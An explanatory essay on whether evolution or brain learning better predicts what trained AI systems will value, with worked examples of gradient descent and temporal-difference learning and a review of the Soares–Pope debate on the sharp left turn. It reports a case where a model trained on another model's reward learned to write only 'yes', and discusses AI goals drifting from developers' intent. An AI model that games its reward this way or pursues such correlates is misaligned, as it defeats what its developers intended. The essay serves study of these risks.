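# Brains as an analogy for deep learning: temporal-difference learning, gradients and the comparison with evolution

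## Evolution, learning brains and trained networks

Engineers build a modern AI system by running a large network of adjustable numbers on data and changing the numbers a little at a time until the outputs improve, instead of writing its behaviour by hand. The resulting system may work very well, but its developers can learn little from the numbers about how it will act in unfamiliar situations or what goals, if any, it has acquired. People who want to predict these things often reason from two natural processes that have already produced minds: evolution by natural selection, which produced the human species, and the learning a human brain does from experience within a single life. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend, have long disagreed about which is the better guide to AI.

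One round of this debate followed a prediction by Nate Soares (2023) in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*. Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of catastrophe from advanced AI, argues that minds grown by training do not come to care about what their makers train them to care about. He predicts that they will instead value "a bunch of correlates of the training signal", things that merely tended to accompany it, in odd and particular ways. His example is food. Natural selection favoured genes that left more copies of themselves, but humans ended up with a tangle of tastes, including one for frozen but not melted ice cream, rather than a desire for whatever food they believe will spread their genes.

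In the discussion below the post, the commenter 1a3orn rejected the example, arguing that people come to like ice cream by eating it and finding it rewarding, which is learning within one life. 1a3orn thought brains resemble deep learning (the training of networks with many layers) more than evolution does. Oliver Sourbut, who has worked on loss-of-control risk at the UK's AI Security Institute (MATS, *Oliver Sourbut (Oly)*), was less sure. He wrote that brains "might not be using gradients at all", whereas evolution basically is, but that brains are "definitely doing something like temporal-difference learning" (Alignment Forum, *All of Oliver Sourbut's Comments + Replies*). A gradient, roughly, gives the direction in which each number in a network should change, and temporal-difference learning is learning from the gap between one prediction and the next. Sourbut concluded that both comparisons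 were worth keeping.

### Why the choice matters for alignment

Developers control the training signal, meaning the scores, corrections and examples a system learns from, but they would also like to control the system's goals. The comparisons with evolution and with learning brains suggest different answers about how far controlling the signal lets developers control the goals.

If training resembles evolution, the link between what training selects for and what the trained system wants may be loose. Natural selection favoured the spread of genes over a vast number of generations, but the animals it produced want sugar, status and company. A trained system could likewise score very well on everything its developers measure while wanting something that merely accompanied a high score. Sourbut says the comparison was only supposed to show that selecting hard for success at something does not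 necessarily produce a thing that wants it.

If training resembles learning in a brain, the link between what is rewarded and what the system comes to value looks tighter. A child who burns a hand on a stove learns about stoves. A developer who chooses carefully which behaviour to reinforce might then have decent control over the system's values. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, wrote in a reply to Sourbut that he views reward as "chiseling decision-making circuitry into the AI" rather than as a marker of what is best. The AI may then decide for itself what is best. Bad outcomes are still possible, since people pick up addictions and superstitions within one life. But the brain comparison emphasises the particular history of rewards, while the evolutionary comparison emphasises the gap between what a process selects for and what it produces.

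### Networks, losses and gradients

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function built from many simple units, usually in layers. Each unit takes numbers from units before it, multiplies each by a **weight**, adds the products, and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. In *The brain as a blueprint*, a survey of brain-inspired methods in AI, Etter (2025) counts all of these features among those that deep learning took from biological networks. Training adjusts the weights. A large language model has billions of them, and their values store what it has learned.

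Training also needs a **loss**, a single number that grows as the outputs get worse. The **gradient** measures how much a small change in each adjustable weight would change the loss.

A toy network has one input and two weights in a row, with no non-linear step. The input is 2, the first weight 1.5 and the second weight 2, so the output is 2 × 1.5 × 2 = 6. The correct answer is 10, so the loss, measured as squared error, is 16. Raising the first weight by 0.01 changes the output to 6.04 and lowers the loss to about 15.68, a rate of roughly 32 per unit of weight. Raising the second weight by 0.01 instead lowers the loss to about 15.76, a rate of roughly 24. The gradient is therefore (−32, −24). Gradient descent multiplies the gradient by a small step size and subtracts the result from the weights. With a step size of 0.01, the weights become 1.82 and 2.24, the output rises to about 8.15,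 and the loss drops to about 3.4. Repeating this enough times, on enough examples, improves the network. In practice, engineers estimate the gradient from a small sample of the data at each step, so the method is usually called stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

Nudging weights one at a time would take far too long with billions of them. **Backpropagation** computes the whole gradient in one backward sweep. It passes the output error back through the layers, multiplying by the weights on the way. In the toy network, the gradient entry for the first weight is the output error times the second weight times the input, times 2 from the squaring. Updating an early weight therefore requires information about later weights. A computer can easily provide this, but it is much less obvious that a living cell has access to it. Raugel, Seitzer and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment Between Backpropagation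 and the Hierarchy of Brain Responses to Images*, call backpropagation the core learning mechanism of deep learning and say its implementation in the brain is still highly debated.

When a task provides no correct answers to compare with, a system can still be trained by **reinforcement learning**. The system tries actions and receives a **reward**, a number that scores the result, and training makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. For deep networks, this training normally uses gradients too. Sourbut noted in another exchange that the simplest reinforcement learning methods cannot reinforce an action the system has never tried, except as a side effect of reinforcing something similar.

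### Learning in a brain

Biological neurons signal to one another across **synapses**, junctions that strengthen or weaken with experience. A synapse roughly corresponds to a weight in an artificial network, but a biological neuron usually either excites or inhibits all the cells it contacts, while an artificial unit can excite some units and inhibit others. More important here, nobody knows the exact rule by which synapses change during learning, as Etter acknowledges.

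Much of the evidence concerns two parts of the brain. The **cortex**, the folded outer sheet, is central to perception, language and planning. The **striatum**, deeper inside, helps an animal select actions and learn which ones lead to reward. Midbrain cells supply the striatum with large amounts of **dopamine**, a chemical that influences how synapses there change. According to a well-known proposal, dopamine release carries a temporal-difference error, which rises when things turn out better than predicted and falls when they turn out worse. Etter classes this as a global error signal, which reaches many cells at once, and doubts that brains mainly use such signals to work out which synapses to change. They could still help control whether synapses change, or in which direction, when combined with more local signals.

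**Credit assignment** is the problem of working out what was responsible for an outcome, and a brain has to handle two kinds of it. Suppose a chess player loses on move forty because of a blunder on move twenty. Temporal credit assignment means tracing the loss back to move twenty rather than to the harmless moves just before the end. Structural credit assignment means finding which of the brain's many synapses made the blunder look attractive, so that those can be changed. Temporal-difference learning addresses the temporal problem, and backpropagation, as engineers ordinarily use it, addresses the structural one.

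### The three processes compared

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, an essay against the idea that AI abilities will suddenly outrun alignment as human abilities outran natural selection, sets out how evolution and learning fit together in one generation of animals. The generation is born. Its members learn throughout their lives, collectively performing many billions of steps of learning. They die, and all that they have learned dies with them. Differences in reproductive success then shift the balance of inherited traits slightly, and the next generation begins. (Humans partly escape the loss by teaching one another, a point that matters later.)

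The training of a network has no such break. Each update starts from the weights that the previous one left behind.

| | Evolution | Learning in one brain | Training a network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | How common each gene variant is in a population | The strength of synapses | The weights |
| What drives the change | Differences in survival and reproduction, along with chance | Experience, including reward; the exact rule is unknown | The gradient of a loss or of a reward-based objective |
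| How often | Once per generation | Throughout life | After each batch of data, until training stops |
| What survives at the end | The genes, but not what each animal learned | Nothing in the brain after death; only what others have picked up | The final weights, which developers can copy exactly |

These processes can be matched with one another in more than one way. Buckman's *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* pairs training with evolution and treats the start of a session with a finished model as the model's birth. On this view, backpropagation calculates the kind of update that natural selection makes, but far more efficiently. Learning within a lifetime would then correspond to what a model picks up from the text of one conversation, with its weights fixed. Buckman also raises as a difficulty for this pairing that language models already have more parameters than human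 DNA has room for, and that a model at the start of a session is far more capable than a newborn baby.

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, draws the analogy differently. In an answer to *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (CuriousApe11, 2023), he wrote that evolution mostly designs a learning algorithm, by searching over such things as the brain's layout and reward function, and that the brain then does the learning. On this account, evolution's counterpart in AI is closer to the engineers who choose a network's design and rewards, and training corresponds to a childhood. Byrnes contrasts his view with a school of psychology, represented by Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, that gives learning within a lifetime a smaller part, and he places Soares nearer to that school. The disagreement about AI therefore rests partly on an older one about how much of the human mind genes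 specify. The more they specify, the more evolution itself counts as the process that made the mind.

### How developers train language models

Most of the argument now concerns large language models, which are trained in stages. In pretraining, the model reads an enormous body of text and predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one). The loss depends on the probability the model gave to the actual next token. With the usual formula, it is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. Developers then fine-tune the model on examples of good responses, and afterwards use reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and its scores serve as the reward. Developers have since added much more reinforcement learning on problems where a program can check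 the result, such as mathematics and coding. Gradients drive the weight changes at every stage, but the source of the training signal varies, so a comparison that suits pretraining may suit the later stages badly.

A commenter under Soares's post, who rejects his prediction, described a case from their own work in which reward from another model went wrong. The commenter had a language model answer a yes-or-no question about a piece of text, and used its answers as the reward for training another model. But a language model is more likely to produce "yes" after reading text that contains the word. The model being trained first became slightly more agreeable, then began every sentence with an affirmation, then used several per sentence, and finally wrote nothing but "yes".

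Engineers normally guard against such a collapse by penalizing outputs that drift too far from the original model's. Here the penalty did not help enough, because the original model also rated another "yes" as likely after several in a row. Averaging the weights of the two models partly fixed the problem.

The case is one developer's account of one training setup, and both sides of the dispute can cite it. The model learned a correlate of the training signal, much as Soares would predict. But it learned this in small steps, each of which followed from what the evaluator had rewarded, and the commenter treats the result as a flaw that better engineering can remove.

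### Two claims in one remark

Sourbut says that brains do something like temporal-difference learning and that they might not use gradients. The first claim is about how brains connect an outcome with what came before it, and the second is about what determines which synapses change. The first can be true whether or not the second is, since a system can use gradients to act on a temporal-difference error. Sourbut allowed that brains might turn out to do something equivalent to gradient descent. His statement about evolution also has a specific basis, since *Genes did misalignment first* reports that he had worked out conditions under which natural selection and gradient descent are equivalent.

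Turner replied to Sourbut by asking whether any of this matters. Many different settings of the weights can fit the same training data, and they may behave differently on new data. Which settings a network ends up with depends on its inductive biases, its built-in leanings towards some solutions over others. Turner asked what would follow if those leanings came less from gradient descent than from how a network's design translates weights into behaviour. In that case, finding that brains use gradients, or that evolution in effect does, would be rather weak evidence about which of the two a trained model resembles.

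## How temporal-difference learning relates to gradient descent

Temporal-difference (TD) learning uses each prediction to correct the one before it. A chess player who judges a position to be winning, and two moves later judges it to be about even, can conclude before the game ends that the earlier judgment was probably too optimistic.

The learner keeps a **value** V(s) for each situation, or state, s. This is the total reward it predicts from that state onwards, usually with later reward counted for less. When the learner moves from state s to state s′ and receives a reward r, the TD error is

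δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later reward counts. The sum r + γV(s′) is the **target**, a revised estimate that includes one step of real experience. The learner then moves its old estimate part of the way towards the target:

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

The learning rate α sets how far it moves. Researchers call this use of one estimate to correct another bootstrapping.

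*A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes TD learning as an extension of the Rescorla–Wagner model, an account of animal conditioning in which an unexpected outcome causes more learning than an expected one. That model treats a whole trial as a single event, while TD learning follows the moments within a trial. TD learning can therefore also explain how animals time their responses, and how a cue that merely precedes another cue comes to produce the same response.

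### A worked example

Suppose a light comes on (the cue), a delay follows, and then a drop of juice arrives, worth a reward of 1. Let α = 0.5 and γ = 1. The values of the cue and the delay both start at 0, the end of the trial has a value of 0, and the learner updates at every step.

On trial 1, the move from cue to delay brings no reward and both values are 0, so the error is 0. The juice then produces an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and V(delay) rises to 0.5. V(cue) is still 0, although the cue began the sequence that led to the juice. On trial 2, the move from cue to delay produces an error of 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, which raises V(cue) to 0.25. The juice then produces an error of 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5, which raises V(delay) to 0.75. After trial 3, the values are 0.5 for the cue and 0.875 for the delay.

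The cue's appearance also produces an error. If the cue comes at unpredictable moments, the waiting period before it predicts very little, so for simplicity the value of that period stays at 0 here. The error when the cue appears then equals the current V(cue).

| Trial | Error when the cue appears | Error when the delay begins | Error at the juice | V(cue) after the trial | V(delay) after the trial |
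|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.688 | 0.938 |
| 5 | 0.688 | 0.25 | 0.063 | 0.813 | 0.969 |

Apart from rounding, the three errors in every row add up to 1, the size of the reward. Learning moves the error from the juice to the earliest event that predicts it. Researchers have also seen this shift in recordings of dopamine cells. If the juice doesn't arrive on trial 6, the error at that moment is 0 + 0 − 0.969, or about −0.97.

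### From a table to a network

The example stores a separate number for each state. A chess program cannot do this, because there are far too many positions. It can instead use a network whose weights w produce a value V(s; w) for any position, so that learning about one position also changes the values of others. The update becomes

w ← w + αδ∇V(s; w)

Here ∇V(s; w) is the gradient of the value rather than of a loss, so a positive error moves every weight in the direction that raises V(s). The weights with the largest effect on V(s) change the most. The table is the special case in which each weight is the value of one state. The gradient is then 1 for the current state and 0 for the rest, so the network rule reduces to the earlier one.

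TD learning in a network thus uses gradients, and in a deep network backpropagation computes them. But the rule is not gradient descent on the TD error. If the loss is ½δ², both V(s) and V(s′) depend on the weights, and full gradient descent gives

w ← w + αδ[∇V(s; w) − γ∇V(s′; w)]

TD learning accounts for how the weights affect the prediction but ignores how they affect the target, which includes V(s′), so researchers call it a **semi-gradient** method. *Target-Based Temporal Difference Learning* (2019) gives another interpretation of the rule, in which the learner repeatedly fixes a target using its current weights, takes one ordinary gradient step towards it, and then sets a new target.

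The missing part matters even in the juice example. On trial 2, the move from cue to delay has an error of 0.5. TD learning raises V(cue) from 0 to 0.25 and leaves V(delay) at 0.5. Full gradient descent would also lower V(delay) to 0.25. But V(delay) was already too low, since juice always follows the delay, so full gradient descent would make the more accurate estimate worse to match the less accurate one.

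Full gradient descent is also harder when a state can lead to several others. The natural loss is then the square of the state's average TD error, and an unbiased estimate of that loss's gradient generally requires two independent samples of what happens next, but an animal gets only one. *Target-Based Temporal Difference Learning* points out that the standard TD rule avoids this problem.

A learner could also wait until the trial ends and use the reward it received as the target. That target would not depend on the weights, so the updates would be true stochastic gradient descent. But the learner would have to remember every state until the outcome arrived, and would often learn more slowly.

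### Why no fixed loss has this gradient

Barnard showed in 1993 that TD learning is not, in general, gradient descent on ½δ² or any other loss. *Stochastic Approximation with Markov Noise* (2020) also concludes that no function has the TD update as its gradient when values are weighted sums of inputs.

The juice example shows why. If two updates are slopes of the same smooth surface, the effect of the second weight on the first weight's slope must equal the effect of the first weight on the second's. The update to V(cue) is proportional to V(delay) − V(cue), so raising V(delay) by 0.1 raises the error behind that update by 0.1. The update to V(delay) is proportional to 1 − V(delay), so changing V(cue) does not affect it. The two effects are unequal, so no smooth surface can have both updates as its slopes.

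However, *Approximate Temporal Difference Learning is a Gradient Descent for Reversible Policies* (Ollivier, 2018) proves that the average TD update is exact gradient descent if the learner, in the long run, moves from s to s′ as often as from s′ to s. The reverse move then supplies the gradient terms that TD omits from each forward move. A random walk through a network of two-way streets meets this condition. The loss combines errors in the values with errors in the differences in value between neighbouring states, and the differences matter more as γ approaches 1. The result holds for neural networks as well as tables, but Ollivier calls the condition restrictive. It fails in tasks with irreversible steps, such as an animal drinking juice or a chess game reaching checkmate.

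For values that are weighted sums of inputs, *Temporal Difference Learning as Gradient Splitting* (2020) finds a looser relationship that does not require reversibility. The paper calls the average TD update a splitting of the gradient of a particular quadratic function. Up to a constant factor, the update moves the weights towards the solution as much as a gradient step would, but it can also move them sideways. This helps explain why TD learning works in the standard case, where the learner trains on each state about as often as its own behaviour leads there.

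### How the rule can diverge

Gradient descent with small enough steps keeps reducing a fixed loss. A TD update can move the target as well as the prediction, and sometimes the target moves faster.

Suppose a single weight w sets the values of two states: V(A) = w and V(B) = 2w. State A always leads to state B, and neither state gives a reward, so the correct weight is 0. Let γ = 0.9, α = 0.1 and w = 1. The error on the move from A to B is 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8, so the temporal-difference rule raises w to 1.08. This raises V(A) by 0.08 but its target by 0.144, so the next error is larger. Each repetition multiplies w by 1.08, and after 100 of them w is about 2,200. Full gradient descent on the same error would multiply w by 0.936 each time, bringing it steadily towards 0.

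This runaway growth also depends on which moves the learner trains on. If it trained on the move from B to the end as well, with no reward there, the error would be −2w and the update would cut w by 40 percent, far more than the 8 percent gain from A. The growth continues when the learner keeps training on the move out of A and seldom or never on the move out of B. This can happen in **off-policy** learning, where the learner evaluates one way of acting using experience gathered under another.

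*Residual Algorithms* (Baird, 1995) gives the best-known complete example of TD learning diverging. The common textbook version has seven states and no rewards. The learner evaluates a policy that always moves to the seventh state, but its experience comes from behaviour that visits all seven equally often. The estimated value of each of the first six states is twice its own weight plus a shared weight, and that of the seventh is its own weight plus twice the shared one. Setting all the weights to 0 gives exactly the right values, yet from the usual starting point TD learning sends the weights towards infinity, however small the steps. This happens even when the learner averages over every possible move, which removes all randomness.

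This happens largely because of the shared weight. Updates to the first six states push it up towards a target that includes twice that weight. The seventh state leads back to itself, so with γ = 0.99 its error is one hundredth of its value, and its updates barely push the weight down.

Researchers have since found stable alternatives. *Baird Counterexample is Solved* (Yao, 2023) credits a family of algorithms called gradient TD with removing the divergence. *Stochastic Approximation with Markov Noise* explains that these algorithms use an objective called the projected Bellman error. Roughly, they take the targets for all states, find the closest set of values that the weights can produce, and reduce the distance between those values and the current ones, so they have a real loss to descend.

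Ordinary TD learning is often stable. Gordon's *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region* proves that the weights of two TD algorithms, Sarsa(0) and V(0), stay within a bounded region, although they may oscillate without settling. The backgammon program TD-Gammon used V(0), but with a neural network, whereas most guarantees of this kind assume that values are weighted sums of fixed inputs.

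Settai, Kozuno and Ito (2026), in *On the Convergence of Semi-Gradient TD*, prove a convergence guarantee for a two-layer network that also learns its own internal features. If the target is held still, noise and regularization (a penalty that discourages large weights) make the network settle towards the best fit for that target at a rate ρτ. Another quantity, L_p, measures how sensitive the learning problem is to movement of the target. If ρτ is greater than L_p, the network settles faster than the moving target can disturb it, and the weights converge exponentially fast to a single solution. The noise and the penalty also introduce error into the learned values, and Settai and colleagues prove an upper limit on this error. Their proof treats the network as so wide that its weights form a continuous distribution, so it does not show that the deep networks used in practice will be stable.

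### A single layer, and dopamine

The network rule becomes very simple when the value is a weighted sum of inputs, V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, as in a network with one linear layer. Raising w₁ slightly changes V at a rate of x₁, so the gradient is just the list of input activities. The change in each weight is

Δwᵢ = αδxᵢ

Each connection needs only the activity of its own input and the error δ, which is the same for every connection. No signal has to travel backwards through the network.

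This rule also reproduces blocking, which the psychologist Leon Kamin first demonstrated in rats. Suppose a light already predicts food perfectly, with a weight of 1, and an experimenter then presents a tone alongside it. The food arrives as predicted, so δ is 0 and the tone's weight does not change. Animals trained this way likewise learn little or nothing about the tone.

The striatum seems to have what semi-gradient learning requires. It receives inputs from cortical cells, and fibres that release dopamine lie very close to many of the synapses where those inputs arrive. If dopamine carried δ and each synapse changed in proportion to dopamine multiplied by presynaptic activity (the activity of the cell sending the signal), the striatum would be following the semi-gradient of its own value estimate. Because δ becomes available only after the animal has moved to the next state, each synapse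 would also need to keep a brief trace of its recent activity.

Neuroscientists often describe a **three-factor rule**, in which the change in a synapse's strength also depends on the activity of the receiving cell. This fits the semi-gradient too, because if the receiving cell passes its total input through a non-linear function, the gradient for each weight is the input activity multiplied by the slope of that function. For example, when the cell is firing as fast as it can, the slope is close to 0, so its synapses should hardly change.

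Sourbut's contrast between temporal-difference learning and gradients is therefore too broad. A brain that multiplied a dopamine error by presynaptic activity would be using a gradient, at least for one layer of synapses. Whether brains use gradients through many layers is an open question.

Suppose a network has two layers, and two cells in the first layer feed the value estimate through weights of 2 and −1. Both cells receive the same input and respond to it equally steeply, and δ is positive. More activity in the cell with weight 2 raises the value, while more activity in the other lowers it, so the gradient strengthens the active synapses onto the cell with weight 2 and weakens those onto the other. If both cells receive only the same dopamine signal, the single-layer rule strengthens both sets of synapses. Following the gradient requires giving each cell information about its own effect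 on the output, and whether brains can do this is still disputed.

In artificial networks, backpropagation computes the gradient. In *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, Al Mubasher and Awad (2026) survey network designs ranging from ordinary layered networks to ones whose units emit spikes like biological neurons. They find that the ways networks compute have become much more varied, but training at the largest demonstrated scales still relies on backpropagation and closely related methods.

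### Where AI training uses temporal-difference learning

TD learning is common in reinforcement learning for games and control. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) names Q-learning and Sarsa as methods that use it to choose actions as well as to predict reward. Q-learning gives a value Q(s, a) to each action a in each state, and its error is

δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state. Sarsa uses the value of the action the learner actually takes next.

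Deep Q-learning computes these values with a deep network. The best-known version, the deep Q-network (DQN), learned to play Atari games from screen images. DQN is off-policy because it trains on stored experience from earlier behaviour. It also uses bootstrapping and a neural network, and training can diverge when all three are combined. Engineers reduce this risk by calculating targets with a second copy of the network, which they hold fixed for many steps. Between refreshes of the copy, the main network takes ordinary gradient steps towards targets that do not change with its weights. In 2026, Dudhabhate and Costa still described TD learning as a cornerstone of several modern AI algorithms.

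**Policy-gradient methods** adjust the probabilities of actions directly, making an action more likely if it turned out better than expected. Some of them train a value network to supply the expectation. In an actor-critic design, the actor chooses actions and the critic estimates value, and a TD error can train both. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which OpenAI used in its early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually has a value network and combines TD errors from many steps. A setting called λ controls the mixture. At λ = 0, PPO evaluates an action by a single TD error. At λ = 1 and with no discounting, the intermediate value estimates cancel, just as the errors in each row of the juice table add up to the reward. This leaves the total reward minus the initial estimate. A system can therefore have a value network and do little or no bootstrapping.

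Language models are pretrained with ordinary stochastic gradient descent on a fixed loss, not with TD learning. The loss is fixed because its target, the next token in the data, does not change with the model's weights. Strong evidence that brains learn from TD errors would therefore give no direct reason to think that they learn as a language model does in pretraining.

Some reinforcement learning for language models also does without a value network. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its R1 reasoning model, released in January 2025, with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same problem, and training compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If two of eight answers are correct and receive a reward of 1, while the others receive 0, the average is 0.25, so the correct answers score 0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. GRPO then divides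 these scores by the spread of the group's rewards and, in its basic form with one reward per answer, applies the same score to every token of an answer. Gradients determine how the weights change, but GRPO has no TD error to distinguish the step that solved the problem from the sentences around it.

Some developers still use value networks. In 2025, researchers at ByteDance published VAPO, a method for training models to reason that keeps the value network. Companies with the most capable models disclose little about their reinforcement learning, so it is unclear how many of them still train a value network in 2026.

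## The case for the brain as the better guide

Sourbut compared the rules by which evolution, brains and networks change, but people who prefer the brain comparison tend to care more about what the rule acts on. 1a3orn wrote that evolution "does not grow minds, it grows hyperparameters for minds". A **hyperparameter** is a setting that engineers choose before training starts, such as the number of layers or the learning rate. It affects how a network learns but does not store what the network has learned.

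### Genes, synapses and weights

Quintin Pope developed this idea in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023), a response to a podcast interview with Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Pope divides every learning system into three levels.

| What the level does | In a person | In an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Sets up the learning process | Genome | Training code |
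| Stores what the system has learned | Synapses | Weights |
| Applies it to the current situation | Activity of neurons | Activations, the numbers that pass between units |

Natural selection acts almost entirely on the first level. Gradient descent and whatever rule changes synapses act on the second. A child of French speakers inherits a brain that can learn a language, but still has to learn French. Pope allows that genes directly specify some circuits, including those that regulate the heartbeat and probably the reflex that pulls a hand off a hot stove. Genes also influence what people come to value, because they build the circuits that produce reward. But Pope thinks people learn the great majority of what they know, including their values.

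In an earlier post, *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI*, he also prefers to compare systems that have very many parameters with one another, because the number of parameters strongly affects how a system learns. The human genome has about three billion letters, while a brain has something like a hundred trillion synapses. He adds that human lives supply more evidence, because every person is a separate case of a brain acquiring values, whereas human-level intelligence has evolved only once, as far as anyone knows.

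Most of Pope's argument would hold even if brains didn't use gradients or anything like backpropagation. In a later discussion, he accepted that selecting directly among behaviours would be a crude form of gradient descent, and equivalent to it under some simplifying assumptions. He thinks the important difference is that a gene affects behaviour through a long, indirect chain, while a weight affects it much more directly.

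One commenter under Soares's post called the hyperparameter point a nitpick, because the evolutionary example still supports the limited point that Sourbut took from it. Another replied that a lesson from evolution applies to AI training only if the two share the mechanism behind it. So it matters how people came to want ice cream.

### How people came to like ice cream

In a response to Yudkowsky, Pope explains how people came to like ice cream. Ancestors who ate food rich in sugar, fat and salt tended to have more children, so circuits that produce reward for such food spread. People today inherit these circuits. When they eat ice cream, the circuits respond and make them more inclined to eat it again. Companies can make money from food that people strongly want, so they design products to trigger the circuits as much as possible.

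The last part of this story is ordinary reinforcement learning. If eating ice cream had produced no reward, nobody would have learned to seek it out. Pope's lesson for developers is "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions."

Pope also objects to the usual description of the example, in which evolution trained humans on the savannah and that training failed when they were deployed in a world full of ice cream. He thinks ancient and modern people went through separate training runs. Ancient people were rewarded for eating gazelle and learned to like it, and modern people are rewarded for eating ice cream and learn to like that. Two systems trained on different data will usually differ more than one system tested on different data. People who treat the savannah as humanity's training will therefore expect AI systems to be less predictable than they are.

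This removes a piece of evidence for pessimism but provides little evidence for optimism. Developers usually release a language model with its weights fixed, so it encounters new situations without further training. People keep learning throughout life, so they are not a close match for such a model. In a footnote to his essay on the sharp left turn, Pope claims only that human learning is more informative than evolution, which he considers a very low bar.

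Pope's advice is also difficult to follow. He acknowledges that developers often use learned reward functions without knowing exactly what those functions reward. The model that ended up writing only "yes" had received reward for doing so. Learning within one lifetime can also make someone value things that merely accompany a reward. A commenter under Soares's post gave the example of someone who spent happy rainy days by the fire with their family and later prefers rainy days even without the fire or the family.

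Pope partly agrees. He thinks training a system on an objective almost never produces a system that wants to achieve it. In his response to Yudkowsky, he points out that human brains are heavily trained to predict what the eyes will see next, yet people don't sit in dark rooms to make the predictions easier. He likewise expects language models to predict text without wanting to predict it well. Pope and Soares both believe that a trained mind need not want what it was trained to achieve, but they disagree about whether developers can work out what it will want instead from what they rewarded.

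### Why natural selection did not pass on its goal

Anyone who calls evolution a poor model of AI training should still be able to explain why selection for spreading genes did not produce animals that want to spread them. Pope's explanation is that ancestral humans had no concept of **inclusive genetic fitness**, which is roughly an individual's success in passing on genes, including those it shares with relatives. Natural selection therefore could not favour reward circuits that made people value the concept. Pope expects AI systems, by contrast, to have some concept of human values while developers are still training them. A language model, for instance, is trained on text about human values throughout pretraining.

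In the later discussion he added timing as a reason. An animal's actions affect its number of descendants only years later, if at all, so that number would be useless as a reward for learning within one life. Natural selection instead favoured circuits that reward earlier steps, such as sex. Engineers use a similar method, called **reward shaping**, when a reward is rare or late. The drawback is that the earlier steps can be rewarded without leading to the result, as happened when people invented contraception. Developers can respond by changing the reward partway through training, but natural selection cannot correct an animal during its life.

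Alex Turner raises a further difficulty that applies to learned concepts in general. Each brain forms its own concepts from experience, so genes cannot easily specify a circuit that detects and rewards thoughts about, say, a friend. Yet almost everyone cares about other people. Turner thinks solving this puzzle could help with alignment, because the answer would explain how crude inherited signals and a lot of learning produce fairly dependable values. His premise may be too strict. One reader of Pope's essay thought that genes plausibly encode some high-level concepts, such as "snake".

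A critic of Pope accepted that evolution and networks learn differently but did not think the difference mattered. Most functions that fit complicated training data go wrong on inputs unlike that data. The critic therefore expected both evolved animals and trained networks to behave badly, and saw no reason to believe that the inductive biases of networks favour the functions developers want. I think this is the hardest reply for Pope to answer.

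 His account explains why natural selection was likely to miss its target, but it does not show that gradient descent will hit one.

*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023) denies that evolution failed at alignment, arguing that human intelligence enormously increased the success of human genes. If intelligence commonly turned species away from reproducing, we might expect to find the remains of other intelligent species that died out, and we don't. But the missing remains could also mean that such intelligence rarely evolves. A large human population also doesn't answer Soares's point about wants, since people can spread their genes without caring about doing so.

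### Pope's count of updates

People have also used human history to predict how suddenly AI might advance. Human abilities grew enormously while human genes changed very little. The **sharp left turn** is the idea that AI training will similarly produce an inner learning process that gains abilities much faster than training itself can add them, and that alignment methods will not keep up.

Pope explains the human case with a rough estimate. If a brain makes two learning updates per second, it makes roughly 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation (about 630 million seconds), while natural selection makes one. In most species, nearly all of this learning is lost when the animal dies, but humans pass some of it on through culture. Even if only one part in 10,000 survives, culture accumulates information about 100,000 times faster than evolution.

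The two updates per second and the one part in 10,000 are guesses, and the comparison assumes that a brain update stores at least as much information as a generation of selection. Pope thinks it probably stores more. Even if the result is a hundred times too high, culture is still a thousand times faster than evolution, so the conclusion holds.

On this account, human brains improved gradually, and the sudden change came when a vast amount of learning that had always gone to waste began to accumulate. Pope sees no comparable waste in AI, because developers put most of their computing power into one large training run rather than millions of small ones whose results they delete. OpenAI could predict some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with between 1/10,000 and 1/1,000 of the computation, and Pope doubts that all the tuning for GPT-4 used as much computation as the final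 run.

He acknowledges that developers train each new model from scratch, which looks similarly wasteful. But each leading model uses far more computation than the one before. If the increase is tenfold each time, all the earlier runs together used only about a ninth as much computation as the newest, so reusing them perfectly would not help much.

Pope argues that to repeat the human pattern, a developer would have to build one learning process inside another, give the inner one a reward that leaves out the developer's goals, let it make about a billion times as many updates as the outer one, and never supervise it. He compares this to a car company that uses landmines as hubcaps. When its cars explode, other manufacturers learn nothing about their own.

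Pope accepts that AI could progress rapidly, either by speeding up AI research or by gathering new data to train on. He considers the second route riskier because repeated rounds of gathering data and training on it could carry a system away from human values. He expects both to be less abrupt than the human case and easier to study in advance. Replying in the comments to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023), he also rejected attempts to "rescue" evolution as a guide to other aspects of AI development. This claim is much stronger than the claim that brains are the better guide, and the update count alone cannot support it because that count concerns only the speed of progress.

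*Sharp Left Turn discourse* (Byrnes, 2025) describes a different way a jump could happen. Byrnes argues that current models can build up new knowledge only within the text they are working on or during training, which is partly anchored to what humans already know. A better learning algorithm might remove these limits, and the first training run to use it could produce a very different kind of AI. Pope's explanation of the human case doesn't exclude this, because the jump would come from a new algorithm rather than from learning that was previously wasted.

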